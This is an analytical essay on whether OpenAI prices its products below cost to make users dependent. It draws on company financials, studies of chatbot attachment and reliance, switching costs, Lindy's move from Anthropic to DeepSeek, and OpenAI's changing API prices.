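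OpenAI's third-quarter results improved as a share of revenue, but adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion from the second quarter while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. Without a breakdown of those costs, readers can't tell how much went to serving customers and how much to developing new models. The accusation is stronger if most of the money went to serving customers.

### Why tokens can earn money while the company loses it

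Operating profit is gross margin times revenue, minus everything else. For OpenAI in 2025 this was

0.43 × $13.07bn − $26.5bn ≈ −$20.9bn.

Customers paid about $5.6 billion more than it cost to serve them, but OpenAI spent nearly five times that on research, marketing and administration. Even if running the models had cost nothing, OpenAI would have lost $13.4 billion.

In a similar example, the research group Epoch AI sets $6 billion of revenue against $4 billion spent on running a model, for a gross margin of around 30%. Other software businesses typically have margins of 70–80%, but Epoch AI considers 30% high enough to build a business on eventually. The gross profit still has to pay for staff, marketing and the development of the next model.

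These costs are treated separately because they respond differently to increased use. If ChatGPT's users ask twice as many questions, OpenAI needs roughly twice as much computing power to answer them, or less if the hardware or software improves. The cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people use it. Selling more tokens therefore increases a company's losses if it loses money on each one. If it makes money on each one, it can eventually cover its other costs without raising prices, provided that those costs grow more slowly than its sales.

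Critics can fairly object that the price of a token should perhaps cover training, because an AI company that stopped developing new models would soon have nothing that people wanted to pay for. In 2025 OpenAI's research and development spending included $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, which Zitron thinks was mostly for training. Adding that to the cost of revenue brings the total to about $18.1 billion, or $5 billion more than customers paid. In this broader sense OpenAI did sell below cost. But we don't usually compare companies to drug dealers for this, and almost any young company does it if it spends heavily on a product before most of its customers arrive.

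### Anthropic's published figures

Anthropic sells similar products at broadly similar prices, so its filing helps show whether such prices can cover the cost of serving customers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion. In the third quarter, computing costs were 58% of revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

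Sacra warns that this ratio is not a gross margin, because the computing bill covers more than serving customers. Anthropic had 42% of its third-quarter revenue left after paying for all its computing, including model training, so the share left after paying only for the computing that served customers would be higher. Anthropic still reported an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter. Like OpenAI, it can make money on its tokens and lose money as a company, though its losses are much smaller.

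Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the filing doesn't disclose how much Anthropic pays each company or earns through each. These payments could take much of the revenue left after computing costs. Anthropic's success also doesn't prove that OpenAI's prices cover its costs, because OpenAI has hundreds of millions of free users to support and its $200 plan allows far more use than Anthropic's.

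Anthropic's results do show how quickly these costs can change. In the last quarter of 2025, it took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. Two quarters later, it took in more than $2. Nishball and colleagues attribute its higher margins mainly to cheaper token production. They estimate that a newer Nvidia system produces about 17 times as many tokens per second as an older one when each is in its best configuration, while each chip costs about 70% more to own and run. On those figures, a token costs about a tenth as much to produce on the newer system.

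If OpenAI's costs fell at a similar rate, a subscription that lost money in June could be profitable a year later with the same price and limit. SemiAnalysis itself predicted that serving models as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for $20 a month could soon become profitable, although the newest models would remain expensive to run.

OpenAI also has time to wait for this. The Decoder reports that it used up about $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter of 2026 and held more than $73 billion in cash and securities. Its quarterly losses have grown since then, and the money would eventually run out, but OpenAI was far from the position of the supermarkets that raised prices during recessions because they needed the money.

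## Whether users become dependent

"Get them hooked" can mean at least four things. A person may be addicted to a chatbot, use it out of habit, rely on it for work, or find it a nuisance to switch to another. How much OpenAI could charge depends a good deal on which of these is meant.

### Four meanings of "hooked"

People with a clinical addiction have lost control of a habit and continue it despite the harm it does them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* lists the warning signs in young people's AI use as loss of control, impaired functioning, distress and continued use despite bad consequences. The ICD-11, the World Health Organization's manual of diseases, includes gaming disorder but has no diagnosis for chatbot addiction.

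A habit is much weaker than an addiction. Someone who opens ChatGPT every morning without thinking about the alternatives has a habit, and could probably drop it with a little effort. People rely on a tool, as an accountant relies on a spreadsheet, when they do their work worse without it or can't do it at all. A switching cost is the difficulty of moving to a rival AI product, rather than of giving up AI altogether.

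Researchers don't always keep these apart. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, puts "I can't function without you" and "I'm addicted to checking with you" in the same category. For pricing, the difference matters a lot. Suppose ChatGPT is worth v dollars a month to a subscriber, and a rival sells something equally good for r. Suppose also that moving would take two hours of setting up, which the subscriber values at $25 an hour. Spread over a year, that is a switching cost, s, of about $4 a month. The most OpenAI can charge without losing this subscriber is

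highest price = the smaller of v and r + s.

If v is $60 and r is $20, the limit is $24. If the subscriber comes to rely on AI so heavily that v rises to $600, the limit is still $24, because the rival still charges $20.

| Meaning of "hooked" | Cost of giving up AI | Cost of moving to a rival | Effect on the highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical addiction | Distress, perhaps relapse | Small, unless the person is attached to one chatbot | Raises v |
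| Habit | Small | Small | Raises s a little |
| Reliance | Slower or worse work | Small, if the rival is as good | Raises v |
| Switching cost | None | Time, money or lost material | Raises s |

The value of v matters when there is no good rival, or when every company raises its price at once. So dependence on AI in general is a better reason to worry about the industry than about OpenAI. The main exception is a user who has become attached to ChatGPT's personality. No other chatbot is as good for that person, and the attachment raises both v and s.

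### Compulsive use

OpenAI ran the largest study of emotional dependence on ChatGPT with the MIT Media Lab. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search over 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. They focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud because they expected emotional use to be more common among them.

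Even among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional cues. The cues appeared regularly among the top tenth, and in more than half of all conversations for a few people. When Phang and colleagues followed these users over time, the cues mostly stayed level or became less frequent, though they became more frequent for a small group. If ChatGPT generally made people more attached the longer they used it, the cues should have become more frequent overall.

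*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that the two organisations also ran. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each participant got one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three tasks (personal conversations, impersonal ones or whatever they liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that causes harm.

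After a week, average scores were 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, both near the bottom of a scale from 1 to 5. People who spent longer with the chatbot each day finished the month with higher scores on both (regression coefficients of 0.10 for dependence and 0.04 for problematic use). They were also lonelier and saw less of other people.

Those figures are the usual evidence that heavy use makes people dependent, but they can't establish that it does. The researchers assigned the version and the task at random but let participants choose how long to talk, so dependent people may simply have talked for longer. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of using one from that of, say, the holidays.

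The researchers did assign the versions at random, and the versions had small effects. People with the engaging voice spent the most time with ChatGPT, 6.16 minutes a day against 4.35 for text. But after Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, the engaging-voice group was slightly less dependent than the text group (a coefficient of −0.11).

The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.32 minutes a day, when the study required five. Their accounts were free, they could use them for anything, and the usage limits were generally at least as generous as those of the $20 plan. Most people did roughly what the researchers were paying them to do and then stopped. (Nearly half had already been using ChatGPT several times a week, so some may have carried on with their own accounts.)

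#### Wanting more and liking it less

A trial by Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute gives the accusers better evidence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot was one of five versions of the same open model, assigned at random. The researchers made the versions by adjusting the model's internal activations, so that they ranged from cold and formal to very warm and acting eager for a relationship.

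Kirk and colleagues were testing an idea from addiction research, which separates "liking" something from "wanting" it. An addict may keep wanting a drug that no longer gives much pleasure. The researchers measured liking by asking how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by asking how sad participants felt when conversations ended.

In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points. But sadness at parting increased over the month, and did so faster with the warmer versions. People who had used the warmer versions also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used the colder ones. Among people who had only one session, the chatbot's warmth made no significant difference to this rating a month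 later. These results come close to Becker and Murphy's definition of an addictive good, although the researchers measured people's intentions, not their behaviour.

Some 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This is the most alarming figure, but it partly reflects chance, because the researchers sorted everyone into four groups by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell, and with ratings this noisy some people would land in any of the groups. The effect of the warmer versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, one extra person showed this pattern, an increase of about 4 percentage points. Among people who also talked about their feelings and not about politics, it was one extra person for every 11.

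Kirk and colleagues don't call this severe addiction, and think it more likely that heavy use crowds out healthier activities. Over the month, they found neither harm nor benefit to mental health from the warmer versions. Unlike a typical drug, the warmest version put people off, so attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level.

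#### How many people

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. At that rate, the 910 million free users in PitchBook's estimate would include about 1.4 million of them. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that the estimates could change materially. OpenAI also has an interest in a low number. It counted attachment that came at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, so it would probably miss a student who compulsively asks for help with every essay.

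Figures from surveys of students are much higher. The review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17% were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later. In another study, of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, 33% showed addictive patterns and 66% said they had tried to cut down and failed.

These figures are more than a hundred times OpenAI's, and most of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted and whom they asked. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. More than half used college or university students, and almost all were surveys with questionnaires devised for the purpose by the same researchers or earlier ones. Some studies treated "dependence" and "addiction" as synonyms, while others distinguished between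 them. A student who agrees that he depends on ChatGPT for coursework may only mean that he relies on it for that work, not that he is addicted.

A newer review is sceptical even of the more serious cases. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that its 12 studies did not show a distinct behavioural addiction, although people did form bonds that mattered to them. But some users describe their own use as addictive. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, collected 334 Reddit entries from such users. They found people absorbed in role-play, people attached to an artificial companion, and people who couldn't stop asking questions. The endless questioning sounds most like ordinary ChatGPT use. Because the entries were chosen for describing addictive use, they are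 good evidence that it exists but can't show how common it is.

Only one of these studies addresses payment. Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan (2026), in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, gave an addiction questionnaire to 803 undergraduates and found no significant difference in scores between those who used free versions of AI and those who paid. If addiction led free users to pay, the paying students should have scored higher. This is a single survey, and students may pay for many other reasons, but no study seems to have found the opposite.

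A small share of users probably do have a serious problem, and ChatGPT has so many users that this is a lot of people. But they can't provide much of OpenAI's revenue unless they pay far more than everyone else, and a flat monthly fee prevents that. With metered billing, the most compulsive users would also have the largest bills.

### When the tool goes away

Reliance affects far more people, and the experiments on it are stronger. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials, with 1,222 participants in total, that tested what happened when people lost an AI assistant they had just been using.

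In the first trial, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the answers, so they could get a solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. The AI group also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%.

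That 17-point gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded people whose answers during the session suggested they couldn't do basic fractions, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The exclusion rules removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group may have kept more people who were already bad at fractions.

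The second trial fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. With 585 people in the final sample, the gap shrank to 6 points, 71% against 77%. It was still statistically significant, although the difference in skipped problems no longer was. Most of the harm seemed to fall on people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65%, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. (The few who had the AI but ignored it solved 89%, which is a reminder that people chose how to use it and that the choice may reflect what they were like already.)

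The third trial used reading comprehension instead of fractions, and people again did worse once the AI was gone. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version that acted more like a tutor did less harm. Dagnino and colleagues also found converging evidence that over-reliance on AI erodes people's skills.

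Dependence matters for prices because the value of a tool, v, is the difference between working with it and without it. If people get worse at working alone, v goes up even though the tool hasn't improved. Somebody who pastes in fraction problems and copies the answers is drifting towards what Becker and Murphy would call a harmful addiction.

Still, a 15-minute session doesn't show that customers would have to pay whatever OpenAI asks. The researchers tested people immediately afterwards, so the effect may fade. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they lost no money by giving up. The researchers also didn't ask what participants would pay to have the AI back, which would have measured more directly how much a seller could charge. Above all, any decent chatbot can help with fractions and reading comprehension, so losing those skills doesn't tie anyone to ChatGPT.

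### How hard it is to leave

Individual users face mostly small obstacles to leaving ChatGPT. A new chatbot would have to relearn the details in ChatGPT's saved memory, and some people have written custom instructions or grown used to its manner. Memory may do less to keep users than it seems to. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations, and although people clearly noticed, it made little or no difference on most measures. Users may still find it annoying to start again with a new chatbot.

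On the other side, chatbots look much alike, and a question that works in one usually works in another. Many people already use several. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) draws on a February survey in which 49% of American adults said they use chatbots. In the same survey, 44% had used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai (The Next Web, 2026). Those shares add up to 116%, or about 2.4 chatbots per user. Some people may have tried a chatbot only once, but Inflection AI's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (2026), a company survey of everyday chatbot users, found that 91% had at some point used ChatGPT regularly and 64% had used Gemini regularly.

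About nine in ten American chatbot users have therefore tried ChatGPT, and a large share of them already know how to use a competitor, so s is close to zero for that group. They may have no reason to leave, though, since the competitor's paid plan costs about the same.

Data on how many subscribers cancel, especially after a price rise, would settle much of this question, but OpenAI does not appear to publish it. Subscribers' protests when a company tightens its limits don't show how many leave.

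#### Companies

A company has more to lose by switching providers. It may have connected a model to its files and customer database, trained staff to use it, and had lawyers approve the contract. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) quotes figures suggesting that this keeps companies with their providers: only 11% of teams changed their model provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already had.

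But the same paper reports that OpenAI's share of companies' spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Both can be true because companies tend to add providers without dropping any. The average company's spending grew over two years from about $4.5 million to $7 million. If it divided that spending in line with the market shares, its payments to OpenAI fell from $2.25 million to $1.89 million, while its payments to Anthropic rose from $540,000 to $2.8 million. Such a company would not appear among the 11% because it never left OpenAI, even though it spent less there.

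There seems to be no reliable count of customers who moved between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Revenue is a poor substitute, but Anthropic's was much higher than OpenAI's in the second quarter, so OpenAI's early lead can't have shut competitors out of the market.

Once a company has two providers, it can move work between them one task at a time. Routing software does this automatically, sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites one such system that cut costs by 85% on one benchmark and 45% on another, so the saving depends heavily on the type of work. Tom's Hardware relayed a Wall Street Journal report that put the possible saving at up to 95%, and quoted Vishal Misra, a vice dean at Columbia University, who expects the ability to charge a big premium for AI "to diminish".

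Research on actual demand is thinner and less one-sided. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from many companies. Apps commonly used several models at once, and new models won most of their users within weeks. However, some new models mainly took customers from competitors, while others mainly attracted new customers, which suggests that developers don't see all models as interchangeable. Fradkin concludes that providers may be able to keep some pricing power. That power comes from having a model people prefer, which is an ordinary reason to charge more. Developers on OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably quicker to leave a provider than most.

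### Lindy's move to DeepSeek

The best-documented recent case of a company leaving an expensive supplier involves Anthropic, not OpenAI. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with about 25 employees, sells an AI assistant for email and calendars. The company relied largely on Anthropic's models until its founder, Flo Crivello, found that they had become its biggest expense. "Like, more than payroll," he said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). In May and June 2026, Lindy moved most of its work to DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open model that any company can download and run. An American firm hosts it for Lindy.

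Škvorc (2026), in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, describes the move from the inside, as an engineer at Lindy. Changing the name of the model in the software was easy. The work lay in making sure that customers wouldn't notice. Lindy's engineers:

1. replayed real tasks on several cheaper models, and on several hosts, because the same model scored differently depending on who ran it;
2. rewrote their instructions to the winning model until it roughly matched the old setup;
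3. gave it to a small group of users, including their own colleagues;
4. watched for several weeks to see whether people used the assistant less, and increased the share of traffic as long as they didn't.

An earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5, had done well in the first kind of test but failed almost immediately with real users. One user said it felt as if their assistant had had brain surgery overnight. So people get used to how a particular model behaves, and a company that switches models carelessly can lose customers.

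Lindy's costs fell by about 90% on the work it moved from Anthropic, and a rough calculation shows that the switching cost was small by comparison. Lindy's monthly Anthropic bill was larger than its monthly payroll, so even if every employee had spent a whole month on the migration, their wages would have been less than one month's bill. If only 60% of its Anthropic spending had moved, the savings would still have covered those wages within two months.

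Accounts differ on whether Lindy stopped using Anthropic's models entirely. NPR reported that Lindy had moved all of its traffic. Škvorc says it moved most of it, with Anthropic's Sonnet model still available for harder tasks or to users who choose it, and Tom's Hardware reports that Lindy kept Anthropic's models for advanced work such as coding. A partial move seems more likely, and it suggests that a leading company can still charge a high price for tasks that cheap models do badly.

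Few companies have as strong a reason to switch as Lindy did. A bank that spends a thousandth of its payroll on AI might accept a large price rise rather than spend weeks testing replacements. Customers with the largest bills for their size are therefore the most likely to leave, and they are often the heavy users who gain most from OpenAI's flat fees. A reader who commented under the Tom's Hardware article may have been one of them. After GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, changed to usage-based charges, he used up his monthly credit in about five hours, tried DeepSeek, and reported getting 20 hours of work for around $3.50.

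Lindy's own customers changed models without doing anything. Anyone who uses AI through another company's product depends on that company, which can replace the underlying model. Lindy has not tied itself to its new supplier either. In The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek, saving millions*, Crivello said he would go back to Anthropic if it cut its prices.

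## Whether API prices have risen

Whether OpenAI's API prices have risen depends on what a customer wants to buy. Between August 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI more than tripled the price developers pay for its main model. Since Futurism's article in June, it has released an even more expensive model and made most of the others much cheaper.

### The price list

OpenAI charges one price for input tokens, which the customer sends to the model, and a higher one for output tokens, which the model writes. To compare models, imagine a company that sends 1 million tokens of documents and gets back 200,000 tokens of notes. The job costs

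input price + 0.2 × output price.

The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.25 | 10 | $3.25 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 1.75 | 14 | $4.55 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 2.50 | 15 | $5.50 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5 | 30 | $11.00 |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 30 | $11.00 |
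| | GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.50 | 15 | $5.50 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 6 | $2.20 |
| 30 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra, after cut | 2 | 12 | $4.40 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna, after cut | 0.20 | 1.20 | $0.44 |
| 21 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, temporary offer | 4 | 20 | $8.00 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 50 | $20.00 |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | 2 | 10 | $4.00 |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | $0.20 |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 40 | $16.00 |
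| | GPT-6.2 Sol | 2 | 10 | $4.00 |

The first four rows are the accusers' best evidence. OpenAI released GPT-5 to developers at the prices still listed on its *GPT-5* page (*Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*, 2025). GPT-5.2, released on 11 December (TestingCatalog, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 that scores 54% on ARC-AGI-2*, 2025), cost 40% more for both input and output. When GPT-5.4 came out in March, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described its price as "slightly higher". That was fair for output, which went up 7%, but input went up 43%. GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks later and cost twice as much as GPT-5.4 for both input and output.

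OpenAI's *API Pricing* page still listed GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30 on 16 June, the day Tangermann's article appeared. He was therefore right that API prices had gone up, but the half-billion-dollar Claude bill was a poor example.

OpenAI justified these increases by what the models could do. It said in *Introducing GPT‑5.4* that the higher price per token was "to reflect its improved capabilities". *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) described that model as "both more intelligent and much more token efficient" than the one before. Neither announcement mentioned higher costs as a reason.

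However, each increase came with a new model, and customers could keep using the old one at the old price. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 and $15 in March, when it was the newest model. It cost the same in June, when OpenAI advertised it as the "more affordable" choice, and in late August, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page listed it for comparison. In a reply to *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (VeitB, 2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user wrote that GPT-5.6 was the first model since 2022 whose price the company had changed after release. The changes in 2022 and to GPT-5.6 were price cuts.

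An old price only helps while OpenAI keeps the model running. By November, OpenAI had marked GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, as deprecated, which means it plans to withdraw the model. A company that has built its software around a model can put off a price rise for perhaps a year or two by staying on that model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a surcharge on any prompt longer than 272,000 input tokens that doubles the input price and raises the output price by half. The figures in the table assume that the company splits its documents into prompts short enough to avoid the surcharge. If it sent them to GPT-6 Astra in two halves, the job would cost $35 instead of $20.

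However, OpenAI discounts cached input, which is text that the model has recently processed and doesn't need to process again. Cached input cost $0.125 per million tokens on GPT-5 and $0.40 on GPT-6.2 Astra, just over three times as much, while the price of ordinary input rose more than sixfold. Coding agents constantly reread the same files, so the increase for programmers was smaller than the rise in the ordinary input price.

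### The price of the best model

A customer who always wants OpenAI's best model seems to be paying much more. The job cost $3.25 on GPT-5 in August 2025, $11 when Tangermann wrote and $20 in September. The price fell to $16 in November, still almost five times the GPT-5 price.

But GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 were not the top of the range, because OpenAI also sold "Pro" versions that were more accurate and far more expensive. The same job cost $54.60 on GPT-5.2 Pro, and $66 on GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI's price list from late November has no Pro version of Astra. OpenAI labels Astra "GPT-6 Pro" and Sol "GPT-6" in a rate card for ChatGPT.

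If those labels describe the models correctly, the price of the top version has fallen from $66 to $16 since June, and the price of the ordinary version has fallen from $11 to $4, less than a dollar above GPT-5's. This comparison is generous to OpenAI, because a company can label a model however it likes. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis instead treated Astra as the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put Astra's price at 2.5 times Sol's.

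By that measure, the price of the ordinary version has risen from $11 to $16 since June. The disagreement is over whether customers who want the best version now have to buy what used to be an expensive extra.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

Most customers don't need the best model available. A company that was happy with last year's model for sorting its email can look for the cheapest one that does the job equally well, and the price of that level of performance has fallen sharply.

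*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) calculates the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, cost about $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question.

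Estimates of how fast prices have fallen vary with the benchmark and the method, but all of those below show a large fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an earlier study, found a fall of five- to tenfold a year. It also cites other research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics questions and only about threefold on another.

OpenAI's own comparison is close to Epoch AI's. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI claimed that Luna performed about as well as leading models of a year earlier at 6% of the cost per task. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model at about that time. Luna's list price is 14% of GPT-5's, so if GPT-5 is the right comparison, the rest of the saving must come from using fewer tokens.

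In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that AI companies lose a lot of money, so prices may be falling partly because investors are paying. OpenAI's accounts don't support this explanation for the trend. The company spent $3.37 for each dollar of revenue in 2024 and $2.60 in 2025. If it had charged enough to cover its spending, its prices would have been higher in both years but would have fallen slightly faster between them.

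The timing of the fall also counts against the accusation. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a new level of ability drops by 66% a quarter at first, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Customers therefore pay the most at the start and much less if they wait, which is the opposite of introductory pricing.

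In November, less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Sol had matched Astra's overall benchmark score at about 15% of the cost per task. Most of that saving comes from GPT-6.2 Sol's list price per token, which is a fifth of Astra's.

Companies competing to write the best software may feel that they can't wait eleven weeks, and OpenAI can charge them the premium each time it releases a better model. They pay it because the new model is better, which doesn't mean they are unable to leave.

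### The price of a finished task

Customers buy tokens, but what they want is a finished piece of work, and models use very different numbers of tokens to produce one. If the mix of input and output stays the same,

cost of a task = tokens used × price per token.

GPT-5.5 costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, so it has to finish a task in half the tokens for the task to cost the same. If it uses 30% fewer tokens, the task costs 40% more. OpenAI promised most users of Codex, its coding agent, better results with fewer tokens, but it didn't promise to halve the number.

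The price increase from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was much smaller, and using 17% fewer tokens would have offset it on the job in the table. Even so, the education company DeepLearning.AI judged in *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* that the higher price largely cancelled out the model's greater efficiency. It also reported that GPT-5.4 needed twice as many tokens as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to match its performance.

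Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5.6 at different levels of effort and reported in *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) that all three versions offered better value than GPT-5.5. Sol had the same list price as GPT-5.5 at the time, so its customers were getting more for each dollar even before OpenAI cut prices.

OpenAI claims that it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. Independent evidence supports this for coding. Willison quotes a finding by Artificial Analysis that, on its coding tests, Astra at maximum effort cost about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 2 points higher. Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as Sol's, so it must have used roughly 60% fewer.

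The evidence is less clear for general work. The figures Willison quotes put Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' broader Intelligence Index, but the firm's article of 9 September put Astra 6 points ahead. If the two models were level, many customers had no reason to pay for Astra.

All these tests measure tasks that a computer can mark. Mira, another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that real work also involves retries, checking and a person who approves the result. Mira expected those costs to fall much more slowly. This seems right, but most of that extra cost doesn't go to OpenAI.

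A company's total bill can also rise while every task gets cheaper, because its employees give the model more tasks. That would feel like a price increase to whoever pays the bill.

### Why prices came down

Six weeks after Tangermann's article, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), such cuts often come months after a model's release, but these came after three weeks.

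OpenAI attributed the change to greater efficiency. It had used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite some of the software that runs its models, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol's experiments also made token generation over 15% more efficient.

These figures account for Terra's price cut but not Luna's. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, but if the two gains are separate and apply equally to Luna, a token would cost only about 30% less to produce (0.8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70). Suppose Luna tokens that used to sell for a dollar originally cost OpenAI 25 cents to produce, as SemiAnalysis assumes for OpenAI's API as a whole. They would now cost about 17 cents, and the new price of 20 cents would just cover that. If they originally cost 50 cents, they would now cost about 35 cents, and OpenAI would be selling them at a loss.

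The company also credited years of earlier improvements, so its costs may have fallen further than this. OpenAI may also have given up most of a large profit on Luna, or decided to sell Luna at a loss.

OpenAI was under competitive pressure on price, and had been expecting Anthropic to cut its prices since at least June. In August, Anthropic made the introductory price of its Claude Sonnet 5 model permanent, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at the same price. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, published in August, counted price cuts or freezes by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic within six weeks.

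Chinese companies pushed in the same direction. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for frontier GPT-5.6 Sol model* (2026) mentioned them alongside Anthropic when OpenAI made its August offer, and Axios had pointed to cheap Chinese models in July. A list of competitors' prices by Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, allows a comparison using the same job:

| Model | Company | Cost of the job |
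|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 Contributor | Meta | $0.14 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Xiaomi | $0.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | DeepSeek | $0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off-peak | DeepSeek | $1.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, peak hours | DeepSeek | $2.11 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $4.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | $4.00 |

OpenAI had matched the Chinese companies at the cheap end. In the middle of the range, DeepSeek was still charging between about a quarter and a half of OpenAI's price, depending on the time of day. (These models differ in quality and in how many tokens they use, so the cheapest job isn't necessarily the best value.)

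Efficiency and competition can both explain the price cuts. Lower costs make a cut affordable, but a company whose customers can't leave could keep the savings. OpenAI's cuts suggest it worried about losing API customers, the way Anthropic had lost most of Lindy's business to DeepSeek.

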